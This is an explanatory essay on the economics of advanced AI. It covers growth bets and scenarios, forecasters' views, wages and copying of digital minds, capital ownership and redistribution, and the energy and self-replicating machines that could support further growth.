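Moll has also bet against explosive growth. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% higher than a year earlier. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. Those odds are fair if the chance of such growth is 20%, so MacAskill's side probably thinks the chance is higher than that, and Moll's side thinks it is lower.

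Growth must be measured against the highest output per person recorded up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day count AI systems too. Otherwise, copying digital minds could hold down measured output per person no matter how fast total output grew.

The bet tests a narrower claim than the one Moll makes with Imas. Moll would win if growth reached 12% in 2032, though that would contradict their view that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely. The bet also ends well before the 10 to 15 years their claim covers. The odds may understate how confident MacAskill's side is, since they would collect any winnings in a much richer economy, where the money would matter less to them. That doesn't apply to MacAskill's own share, which would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential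 risks.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues quantify the disagreement with a model of the US economy to 2030, published through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic. Like the model of Aghion and colleagues, it divides work into tasks, but here AI and people can share a task. For example, AI may review some contracts while people review the rest. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it improves each task, and how often it replaces people instead of helping them.

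| Scenario | US output in 2030 compared with no AI | Other results by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | AI adds less than half a point to yearly growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | About 4% fewer people work in mental jobs |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Growth reaches 15% a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030, and nearly one in five people in mental occupations is unemployed. Wages in those occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while other workers' wages are 34% higher. Most of the differences between scenarios appear after 2027, so it's still hard to tell them apart using data from 2026.

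Moll and Imas cite the model in their favour because it reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. But that scenario also counts against them, because it shows fast automation of mental work producing 15% growth, at least for a while, without robots or full automation and with almost no contribution from faster research. The scenario would also come close to deciding the bet by 2030 but fall just short, because 15% growth in total output means slightly less than 15% per person when the population is growing.

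AI's effect on research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios, because physical tasks still slow research down and better ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation that can make growth explosive. The model also leaves out any fall in demand when people lose their jobs, and advances in robotics, which is the main reason their projections stop at 2030. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios, but in their survey of 10,980 US adults, the median answers came closest to the "substantial" scenario.

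Two years earlier, the debate had centred on a much lower estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he multiplied the share of work that AI would take over by the average saving on that work. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* reports his result as a 0.71% gain in US productivity over ten years, and contrasts it with scenarios by Korinek in which output grows up to 18% a year. Acemoglu's method is sound for small changes, but the result depends almost entirely on how many tasks AI can do profitably, and his figure reflected AI systems that could do far less than today's. The lowest of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the modest one, is only slightly above his estimate.

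### Signs in current data

Economic data might show in advance that growth is about to accelerate. The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which first appeared in 2015. If machines and software could easily replace other inputs, productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should rise toward 100%, and computers and software should make up a growing part of all capital. Most of the tests were negative. In the positive ones, such as the test for a rising capital share, the changes were too slow to suggest explosive growth within a few decades.

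The test of income shares would look more positive today because the US labour share had fallen to 52.8% by mid-2026. But that decline began long before AI could do much work, so it is weak evidence of an approaching growth explosion. The tests could also miss a sudden change, because they extrapolate from how easily machines replaced people in the past, and that would change if a machine could do new kinds of work.

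More recent data show that AI has had a large effect on investment and a small one on productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US Federal Reserve staff, finds that spending on data centres has risen sharply. Demand for memory chips and other equipment has raised prices enough to affect overall inflation. Many firms have started to use AI, but most still use it lightly or not at all. Its effects on employment look small and mixed, with some signs of change among early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations.

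US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think most of the increase predates the current generation of AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects later. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, so it can't measure the effects of models released since then. But it shows how slowly the economy can respond to AI. By that June, ChatGPT had been available for three and a half years and AI had become much more capable, with little visible effect on total productivity.

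Investors may not wait indefinitely for that effect to appear. In a survey described in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), macroeconomists considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next US recession, though their most common answer was that a recession would not start before 2029. The largest cloud companies plan to raise investment by $500 billion over 2026 levels. A collapse in spending would slow construction of the machines that all the fast-growth models rely on, even if AI were very capable by then.

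### What forecasters expect

Most professional forecasters expect almost no change in growth this decade. The 32 forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) predict that the US economy will grow between 2.1% and 2.4% a year from 2026 to 2029.

For a larger study specifically about AI, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 ordinary Americans between October 2025 and February 2026. The working paper of the same name reports a median forecast of 2.5% growth a year in every group, including employees of AI companies. Typical forecasts from government agencies and private firms were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The median respondent in each group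 also expected AI to advance substantially by 2030.

The economists' forecasts changed surprisingly little when the researchers asked them to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a forecast of 3.5% growth by 2050 in that case. An extra percentage point of growth for twenty years would raise output by only about a fifth. In the task model with an elasticity of one half, machines could add that much by taking over just a tenth of the work people do now, on top of the usual pace of automation. An economist defending such a low forecast would have to believe that firms will be very slow to use AI that outperforms their workers, or that tasks are much harder to substitute than the model assumes.

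The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that participants in a later wave of the institute's regular expert panel thought rapid progress could double GDP growth in advanced economies. That would raise growth from about 2% to about 4%, which is roughly the baseline Moll and Imas propose but still far below what many people at AI companies predict.

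Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders extrapolate from their own fast-changing surroundings to industries that change more slowly. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ less in what they believe about AI than in the beliefs they started with, since they stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground. An economist who starts from 150 years of growth near 2% will want strong evidence before predicting 20%. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu started from a longer record, which includes the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Several countries have also grown more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones.

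Those precedents show that fast growth is possible, but they are a poor guide to growth at the technological frontier, because poorer countries could catch up by copying methods that already existed. Besiroglu's opponent, the economist Matt Clancy, warned that the further a model is applied from the conditions it was designed to explain, the more likely one of its simplifications is to fail. This applies to the slow-growth models too. Economists based their estimates of how easily machines replace people on machines that could do only a small part of human work, so forecasters who apply those estimates to very capable AI are also extrapolating.

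## What happens to wages, population and income per mind?

Fast growth doesn't guarantee that anyone earns more. The models so far describe total output, but each worker's income depends on how many workers share that output, and digital minds could multiply faster than output grows.

### Copying until the wage equals the cost

In an article for the magazine Extropy (1994), Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who is a brain emulation. Someone offers to lend the money for a copy of her. The copy would start with no assets and owe the price of its hardware, but it could earn a lawyer's wage from the first day, with no childhood or law school to pay for. If that wage covers the loan and a life the copy would find worth living, she might well agree. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, but each one adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, so copying continues until the wage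 barely covers the cost of one more. Even if most lawyers refuse, one who keeps accepting is enough to produce this result, and a large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of her.

Thomas Malthus similarly argued in 1798 that human population grows until incomes fall to subsistence. But people reproduce slowly, so output can grow faster than population. Factories could make digital minds as fast as buyers could pay for them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that wages could also fall toward the cost of keeping a machine running, which may be less than a human needs to live on.

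Suppose the hardware for one digital worker costs $400,000, and a person in the same job earns $80,000 a year. If the hardware's price halves every two years and the interest rate is 5%, then by Hanson's formula a year's use of the machine costs about 40% of its price, or $160,000.

| Year | Price of the hardware | Yearly cost of a copy | Wage in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $160,000 | $80,000 |
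| 2 | $200,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 4 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 6 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 | $12,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Nobody makes a copy for the first two years, until a copy breaks even. From then on, the wage of both the person and the copies falls with the price of computers. (The table leaves out electricity and repairs, which would keep the wage above zero.) The fall could be much more sudden if the software arrived when hardware already cost Binder's $3,300 per worker. The wage would then fall toward about $1,300 a year as quickly as companies could build servers.

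In 1998, a reader of Hanson's growth paper asked him why he had assumed that the machines were slaves. Hanson replied that he hadn't, and that his results didn't depend on it. A company that owns its digital workers keeps making them as long as each earns more than it costs. A digital worker that owns itself has to repay the loan for its hardware, and lenders keep financing copies up to the same point. Hanson seems right that ownership doesn't change where wages settle, but it does affect who gets the surplus that each copy yields while wages are above cost. That surplus shrinks as wages approach cost, and Hanson told Gizmodo that slavery has historically offered little profit when wages were close to subsistence.

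The argument holds only if copying is unrestricted. A family of copies could limit its own numbers to keep its wages up, much as a software company charges more than the cost of a download, though this works only for skills that rivals can't learn. Governments could also intervene, and *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, mentions bans, monitoring and limits on the rate of production. Hanson expects a high minimum wage would tempt people to run hidden copies of themselves.

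### Output per person and output per mind

In Hanson's growth model, wages fall with computer prices, by about 35% a year, while output grows 45% a year. Labour's share of output stays constant, so the number of workers grows by the sum of these two rates, about 80% a year, and doubles every ten months. The next table starts with 8 billion people and 8 billion digital minds, and uses Hanson's human population growth rate of 1.5% a year.

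| | Start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1 | 90 |
| People | 8 billion | 9.3 billion |
| Digital minds | 8 billion | 46 trillion |
| Output per person, digital minds counted as equipment | 1 | 78 |
| Output per mind, digital minds counted as people | 1 | 0.03 |

Measured output per head would rise 54% a year if statisticians counted digital minds as equipment, but fall 29% a year if they counted them as people, even though the factories and computers would be the same.

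Economics can't settle which of them is right. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) initially counts only human beings and the planet, but says the list would need revision if credible evidence of artificial sentience appeared. That is a reasonable place to start, but with 5,000 digital minds for every person, adding them to the list would reverse the answer.

The fall in output per mind also overstates how much poorer each digital mind would become. Because the wage follows the price of computers, a year's wage always buys the same amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom note that virtual goods are cheap compared with human housing and transport, so a digital mind might live well on a very low income. But if wages fell to their floor, it would spend nearly all its income on the hardware it runs on.

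Another objection is that the 46 trillion minds would never exist, because a few very fast ones would be cheaper. A thousand workers who share a hard problem each have to understand it and then coordinate, while one mind running a thousand times as fast has to understand it only once and needs no coordination. However, the parts of a simulated brain have to exchange signals constantly, and beyond some speed extra processors would mostly sit idle until data arrived. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by Hanson that cost rises roughly in proportion to speed until well above the human level. In that range, the reduced need for coordination could favor fewer, faster minds.

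If 46 billion fast minds did the work of the 46 trillion, output per mind would have risen about 26-fold instead of falling 32-fold. The price of an hour's work would have fallen equally far in both cases. Each fast mind would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, and its income for that year would have to cover all of them. Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being a mind gets from a longer life. It also seems a better basis than calendar time for comparing incomes.

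Even at normal speed, populations of this size would need far more hardware than exists. *Futures with Digital Minds* estimates that a trillion minds would need 10^27 operations a second. By Trammell and Korinek's count, that is about 100,000 times the capacity of all Nvidia chips in early 2026. If capacity kept doubling every ten months, as it has recently, reaching that level would take 14 years.

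The supply of energy limits how many digital minds can run on Earth. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman estimates that solar power could supply a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 minds as efficient as the human brain for each person, or about 400 trillion in total. The economy in the table would pass that number less than three years after its last column. From then on, digital minds would compete for a fixed supply of energy, and much of what they produced would go to the owners of that energy.

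### When human wages rise

If a machine can do everything a worker does, the worker can't earn more than the machine costs. In Hanson's model, wages fall because machines keep getting cheaper. In the simpler economy where Y = AK + BL, each person adds B units of output however many machines there are, so the wage stays at B while output grows rapidly.

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Newcomers with the same mix of skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once investors have built enough equipment for everyone. Newcomers with different skills raise the existing population's total wages through gains from trade, though some workers may earn less.

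Imperfect substitution therefore makes a large difference to wages. With an elasticity of substitution of two, wages rise with the square root of output. A fixed factor such as land holds wages down, because more machines on the same land reduce what each additional worker can add. The table shows how the human wage changes when output grows a hundredfold and only the machines improve.

| | No fixed factor | Land earns 5% of income | Land earns 20% |
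|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | Unchanged | Falls 22% | Falls 68% |
| Elasticity of two | Rises 10-fold | Rises 8.9-fold | Rises 5.6-fold |

With land at 5% of income, wages fall only if the elasticity is above 20, meaning machines and people are almost interchangeable. In the bottom row, labour's share of income still shrinks to a tenth or less of what it was. Wages can rise rapidly even while labour's share falls.

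Wages can fall even without a fixed factor if better robots draw investment away from the tools that people use. Trammell and Korinek call this labour-depleting technology. In their example, investors again split capital between equipment for people and robots, which here work in a sector of their own. If equipment earns a third of income in the human sector, a fourfold improvement in robots halves the human wage because people, though as capable as before, have less equipment to work with. To keep wages from falling, technology that helps workers has to improve at least half as fast as the robots.

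### Wages that rise first and collapse later

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the period before full automation. In their model, tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, and machines take them over from easiest to hardest. Automating another task pushes wages up by putting idle capital to better use and down by crowding workers into the remaining tasks.

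The simulations start from an economy resembling a rich country, with 61% of tasks automated and two thirds of income going to labour. If automation then advanced faster than anyone could build new machines, the formula would give the following results.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 75% | 2.71 | 0.91 | 34% |
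| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

When 82% of tasks are automated, each remaining task has as many workers as each automated task has machines. Labour is no longer scarce, some people go back to doing work that machines can do, and a worker earns no more than a machine. The wage has fallen by almost two thirds, even though only people can do the other 18% of tasks.

Saving can prevent this as long as new machines arrive quickly enough to keep labour scarce. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow fastest when automation is moderately fast. Automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes wages grow 2% a year in the long run. Automating 9% raises wage growth to its maximum of 18% a year, but automating 12% lowers it to 12%, and automating 18% or more makes wages collapse.

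Korinek and Suh also simulate full automation within 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything, and output ends up growing 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks at once but leaves a long tail of difficult ones, and wages collapse and begin to recover around the ninth year. Adding a fixed factor with a 10% share makes wages peak after ten years and eventually fall to the return on capital, even if automation continues at today's slow pace. Automating research pushes wages up and can make them grow explosively.

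The initial rise in wages is a fairly safe prediction. How far wages later fall is much less certain, because Trammell and Korinek show that the same economic data fit a version of the model in which wages after full automation are much higher.

### Services that only people can provide

In Hanson's model, human wages rise about 30% a year instead of falling 35% if human-only jobs keep a fifth of labour's original weight. Output still doubles every 27 months, so a preference for human service affects wages much more than it affects growth.

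Even people with a weak taste for human services can end up spending most of their income on them. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers people who get at most ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most one from human services such as concerts. If the supply of human services is fixed at one unit per person, they take 9% of spending when each person has one unit of machine-made goods. With five units they take 52%, and with ten units 99%, because people have more machine-made goods than they can enjoy.

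Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts. Armies and litigants may keep spending to outdo one another, and some rich people will always have uses for more money, such as creating more happy minds. Human services also take up the customer's time, so someone who could watch a far better machine-made show might not attend a mediocre human concert even for free. Today wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP.

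Shulman doubts that parents would insist on human nannies, since a robot could be available day and night and draw on experience with millions of children. If incomes were roughly equal, a parent would also have to work about an hour to pay for an hour of a human nanny's time. Korinek and Suh think that humans may keep working as priests, judges and lawmakers for longer, because society might choose not to automate those jobs.

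Trammell's case about labour's share is persuasive, but we can infer less from it about wages. If labour's share fell from 60% to 0.6% and stayed there, growth at the pace of Hanson's machine economy would bring the average wage back to its old level in about eleven years. Until then, life would be very hard for anyone who had only a wage to live on.

### Who owns the machines

A person who earns $40,000 in wages and $2,000 from shares when Hanson's machine economy begins would earn a wage of only $1,250 ten years later. Her investments would bring in $180,000 if she had kept a constant share of all capital, including digital workers or the debts they owe. To keep that share, she must save as much of her investment income as other owners do, roughly three quarters with the preferences Hanson uses, which leaves her about $45,000 to spend. A neighbour who started with no investments would have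 only the $1,250 wage. *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes a passage in which most humans are "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". Whether people live comfortably or marginally on their investments depends mainly on how much they own at the start and how much they save.

Most people own little. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% own no stocks. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest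 income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

The real figure could be even higher, because poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, which contribute nothing to making robots or chips. Land might become valuable, but Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Until now, when the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose, which partly limited inequality. Full automation would remove this limit. If capital earns 15% a year and one family reinvests 80% of its income while another reinvests 40%, the ratio of their wealth will grow 20-fold in fifty years. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machines with plentiful labour.

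*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which automation raises total consumption but makes low-skilled households with few assets worse off. In a related scenario, a tax high enough to eliminate automation would protect these households' wages but cut total consumption by 15% and the capital stock by 39%.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare many ways to redistribute income in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They expect the income share of physical capital, including computers and robots, to approach 100%, because software multiplies faster than the machines it runs on. Lasting redistribution would therefore have to share out the income from those machines. Governments could give everyone a stake in them, or tax capital to pay a basic income that rises with capital's earnings. An AI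 system that owned property would affect a country's citizens as a foreign investor does, since the income would go to neither them nor their government.

Shulman is fairly optimistic about democracies. Governments already redistribute a large share of output, and keeping that share constant while output grew a hundredfold would make people very rich. Auctioning natural resources would raise money without discouraging anyone from producing them. He imagines a typical person who could earn $500,000 a year in wages but receive $100 million from land and resource revenue, and he expects voters to demand that revenue. But a dictatorship with robot soldiers and robot taxpayers has less reason to keep its citizens content.

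All of these plans assume that the recipients are human. If a digital mind cost $1,300 a year to run, a basic income of $10,000 a year for every mind would make it profitable to create digital minds that did no work. Shulman and Bostrom warn that rapid copying would make claims to such payments "effectively insatiable". A country that counted digital minds as citizens would have to limit either the payment or the copying.

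## How much could self-replicating probes add to the resources available?

An economy that doubled every year would run into the Earth's limits in about a decade. Almost all the energy its machines and digital minds use would turn into heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. 80,000 Hours, introducing its interview with Carl Shulman, describes getting rid of this heat as the hardest of the Earth's physical limits to engineer around. Sunlight and minerals are far more plentiful elsewhere in the solar system, and self-replicating probes could use them without anyone launching a whole industry from Earth.

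### How far growth could go on Earth

The world uses about 18 terawatts of power. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the Earth would have to warm by 0.25%, or about 0.7°C, to radiate 1% more heat. Energy use would produce that much extra heat if it grew 67-fold, which is about six doublings. At 670 times present use, the planet would warm by about 7°C, before counting feedbacks such as melting ice.

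Solar panels on the ground partly avoid the problem, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Nuclear power and solar power beamed down from orbit would add all of their heat. Shulman's figure of a million watts per person assumes people harvest 5% to 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, which he considers close to the most the planet could sustain.

The number of doublings that an energy source allows is the base-2 logarithm of its power divided by present use.

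| Energy supply | Watts | Multiple of present use | Doublings | Years at one doubling a year | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth | 2 × 10^16 | 1,100 | 10 | 10 | 350 |
| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 11,000 | 13 | 13 | 470 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 21 trillion | 44 | 44 | 1,550 |

The inputs are rough, but a tenfold error changes the answer by only 3.3 doublings. Shulman rounds present energy use down to 10^13 watts, which would add one doubling to each row. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times today's energy and that solar power in space could supply a billion times more than that, which gives 41 doublings instead of 44.

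Leaving the Earth would multiply the energy supply by about two billion, and an economy that doubled every year would use up the increase in 31 years. Output could grow somewhat further than energy use if machines became more efficient.

Computing is a natural candidate to be the first industry to leave Earth, because its product weighs nothing. 80,000 Hours imagines billions of digital researchers on orbiting chips, sending drug designs and other results back to Earth. The hardware would be bulky, though. In orbit, heat can leave only as radiation, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about a square kilometre of radiators near room temperature, plus about three square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. A few of these could be launched from Earth, but anyone who wanted millions would have a strong reason to make the panels and radiators from material already in space.

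### How a machine could copy itself

Von Neumann worked out both the growth rate of a self-expanding economy and the logic of a self-copying machine. He imagined a machine with a tape of instructions, surrounded by spare parts. It picks up parts one at a time, checks whether each is the one it needs, and joins those together until it has built a copy of itself.

Von Neumann's self-replicating machine uses its tape of instructions twice. It follows the instructions to build a new body without a tape, then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy. The tape therefore has to describe only the body. If it also had to describe itself, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

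A self-replicating machine on the Moon would have to make its own parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the record of a summer study that NASA sponsored in 1980, describes how this could work. Robots dig up lunar soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which separates the minerals and extracts the elements. A fabrication plant casts parts from metal or molten basalt and finishes them with lasers. Other robots assemble the parts and inspect the results, while a central computer schedules the work.

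The hardest requirement is what engineers call closure, which means the factory can make everything it contains. Each part it cannot make requires another machine, which has its own parts. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, the machines that make them contain 900 new kinds, the machines that make those contain 810 more, and so on. The total would approach 10,000 kinds. If each round added as many new kinds as the one before, the total would grow without limit. Industry on Earth makes all its own machines, so a finite list of parts is enough for closure, but nobody knows how short that list can be.

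Chemistry adds a similar problem. The amount of soil needed for each kilogram of machine is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is an element's share of the machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the plant recovers. The study assumes a recovery of 93%. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium, so a machine that is one tenth aluminium needs only 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram. The same soil contains just 14 parts per million of copper, so a machine that is 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms. The NASA design accordingly uses aluminium wire, with insulation spun from basalt.

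By the study's estimate, a factory designed around 18 elements could make all its materials from 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. A factory using the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need almost 3,000 kilograms. In both cases, 14 kilograms of soil or less would supply 90% of the machine's mass, so importing the rest from Earth may well be cheaper than extracting it.

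Electronics are the obvious thing to import because they weigh little, but making them requires extreme purity, tiny features and a lot of testing. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980), robots that make heavy equipment produce about 1,600 times as much per second, per kilogram of robot, as robots that make chips. The NASA study also lists ball bearings and precision instruments as likely imports. Engineers sometimes call such imported parts "vitamin parts".

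### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team designed a 100-tonne "seed" factory, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon. Robots would spend the first year unpacking it into a disc 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. After that, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components per working year, enough for one copy of itself. A working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night.

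| Working years | Calendar years | Factories, if each builds its own copy | Factories, if all cooperate on each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 83 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 12,367 |
| 18 | 36 | 131,072 | 37 million |

Cooperation speeds up growth because each new factory starts helping to build the next one as soon as it is complete. With N factories at work, the next copy takes only 1/N of a year, and the total multiplies by about 2.7 every working year instead of 2. After 18 working years, cooperating factories would produce 3.7 billion tonnes a year, which Freitas and Gilbreath compare to humanity's entire industrial output at the time. Even without cooperation, there would be about three billion factories after 65 calendar years, enough to cover the Moon.

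These figures come mostly from compound growth, with very little engineering behind them. The team chose 100 tonnes and one year as plausible starting values, then checked whether the necessary equipment would fit. They estimate that the equipment would weigh 63 to 146 tonnes and need 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power, so the check rules out very little. The cooperative column also depends on millions of factories being able to share the work on a single copy with no loss of time. The slower column, with one doubling every two calendar years, is safer and no faster than most estimates for automated factories on Earth.

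### What partial copying saves

Earlier studies that the NASA team cites found that factories in space could make 90% to 96% of their mass locally. At 96%, each tonne of imports is enough for 25 tonnes of factory, so building the 131,072 factories in the table would take about 520,000 tonnes of deliveries from Earth. Making most of the mass locally cuts the number of launches by a constant factor, but deliveries still have to double whenever the industry does, unless the factories can make everything they need.

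In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a probe of about 70 kilograms on this principle. It mines asteroids with a robotic arm, mixes metal powder with an organic binder, prints mechanical parts from the mixture and heats them to fuse the metal. The probe carries chips, sensors, solar cells, lasers and wiring from Earth for each future copy, and makes structures, antennas and most of the mining and printing equipment itself. Printers that can make electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms, so including one would more than double the probe's mass.

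The self-replicating probe can reproduce about 70% of its own mass. At that share, it has to make around 17 copies before launching it costs less than launching ordinary probes. Each copy saves very little because its imported parts weigh 21 to 23 kilograms, while an ordinary probe, which has no mining or printing equipment, weighs only 25 kilograms. The break-even point falls to 7 copies if the probe can reproduce 75% of its mass, and to 4 at 90%. Cheaper rockets would not change these numbers, because launches of both kinds of probe are priced by the kilogram, but they would shrink the savings available to cover the replicator's development, which the comparison leaves out.

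In *An Economic Analysis of Near-Term Self-Replicating Probes for Space Exploration*, Borgue and Panarotto (2021) simulated probes that varied in weight, the share of parts they can copy, travel time and the time they need to gather material. They concluded that small, partially replicating probes are economically worthwhile for exploration. Supplying a growing economy is a much harder test, since an exploration programme can stop after a few dozen copies.

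The hardware is at an early stage. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx have collected samples from asteroids, and a printer on the International Space Station began making plastic parts in 2016. The company Planetary Resources has printed an object from meteorite metal. But none of the asteroid-mining companies that Borgue and Hein reviewed in 2020 had fully developed and tested its extraction equipment for use in space. Borgue and Hein also considered AI too weak to run a large factory alone, which is partly why they kept the probe small enough for people to supervise from Earth. AI has improved a lot since then, but better software alone doesn't show that a printer or a refinery will work in weightlessness.

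### A probe that builds its successor

Freitas designed an interstellar probe in the same year as the NASA study. It has to make everything itself, because no deliveries would reach it. The probe flies to a nearby star at about 12% of the speed of light and lands a 443-tonne seed on a small moon of a gas giant. Over 500 years, the seed grows into a 346,000-tonne factory with 13 kinds of robot. The factory then takes another 500 years to build a new probe. The probe weighs 10.7 million tonnes, 94% of which is fusion fuel that robot balloons collect from the gas giant's atmosphere.

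The seed grows only 1.3% a year, doubling every 52 years, but this growth makes the mission possible. The original machines would take 390,000 years to build the new probe if they did not build more machines first.

The design also shows how much rare elements and electronics matter. The factory digs up 108 tonnes of ore for every kilogram of probe, not counting fuel, two thirds of it for molybdenum alone. Making enough computers for the factory would at first have required about 700 tonnes of just the robots that fabricate electronics, well over the mass of the entire seed. Freitas avoids this by having some of the robots copy themselves for 267 years before they switch to making electronics.

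Freitas calls the design a preliminary sketch, and it assumes roughly a tenfold improvement on 1980 technology. With a generation time of 1,000 years, the probes would add almost nothing to an economy that doubles every year or two. A faster design would mainly need better chemical plants and chip-making robots.

Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, calculated when a self-replicating probe is worth sending. In their main case, ordinary probes leave home every 10 years, while the first replicator takes 100 years to build and its descendants take centuries to make each copy. All the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light. If each ordinary probe visits only one star, ordinary probes return information faster than replicators for about the nearest 1,000 stars, out to about 100 light-years. If each can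 visit many stars, replicators are faster only beyond about a million stars and 1,000 light-years.

Suppose a replicator costs Q, and an ordinary probe costs q and visits n stars. Replicators are then cheaper per star if the programme covers more than n × Q/q stars. Freitas estimates that a replicator costs at least 100 times as much as an ordinary probe, so the threshold is at least 100 stars if each ordinary probe visits one star.

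These thresholds apply to exploration, where a single visit is enough. A society that wanted energy and materials from another star would need a factory there anyway, so the argument for replication is stronger for gathering resources than for exploration.

### Dismantling Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how to capture the Sun's whole output, the last row of the energy table, in a few decades in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They would dismantle Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at its present distance from the Sun, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre. That is enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, and the mirrors could be far thinner.

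Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power mining machines and electromagnetic launchers. The launchers throw material into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, so mining speeds up. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, that half of the planet's material is usable, and that it takes five years to process the material and move the collectors into orbit.

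On these figures, a square kilometre of collectors can power the lifting of enough material for about 670 more square kilometres in five years. At that rate, collectors would surround the Sun after just under six five-year periods, which fits the 31 years in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation. Most of Mercury's mass would leave in the last four years. Overcoming the planet's gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, but a completed swarm could supply that in about 40 hours at the assumed efficiencies, so nearly all of the time is spent building up the swarm.

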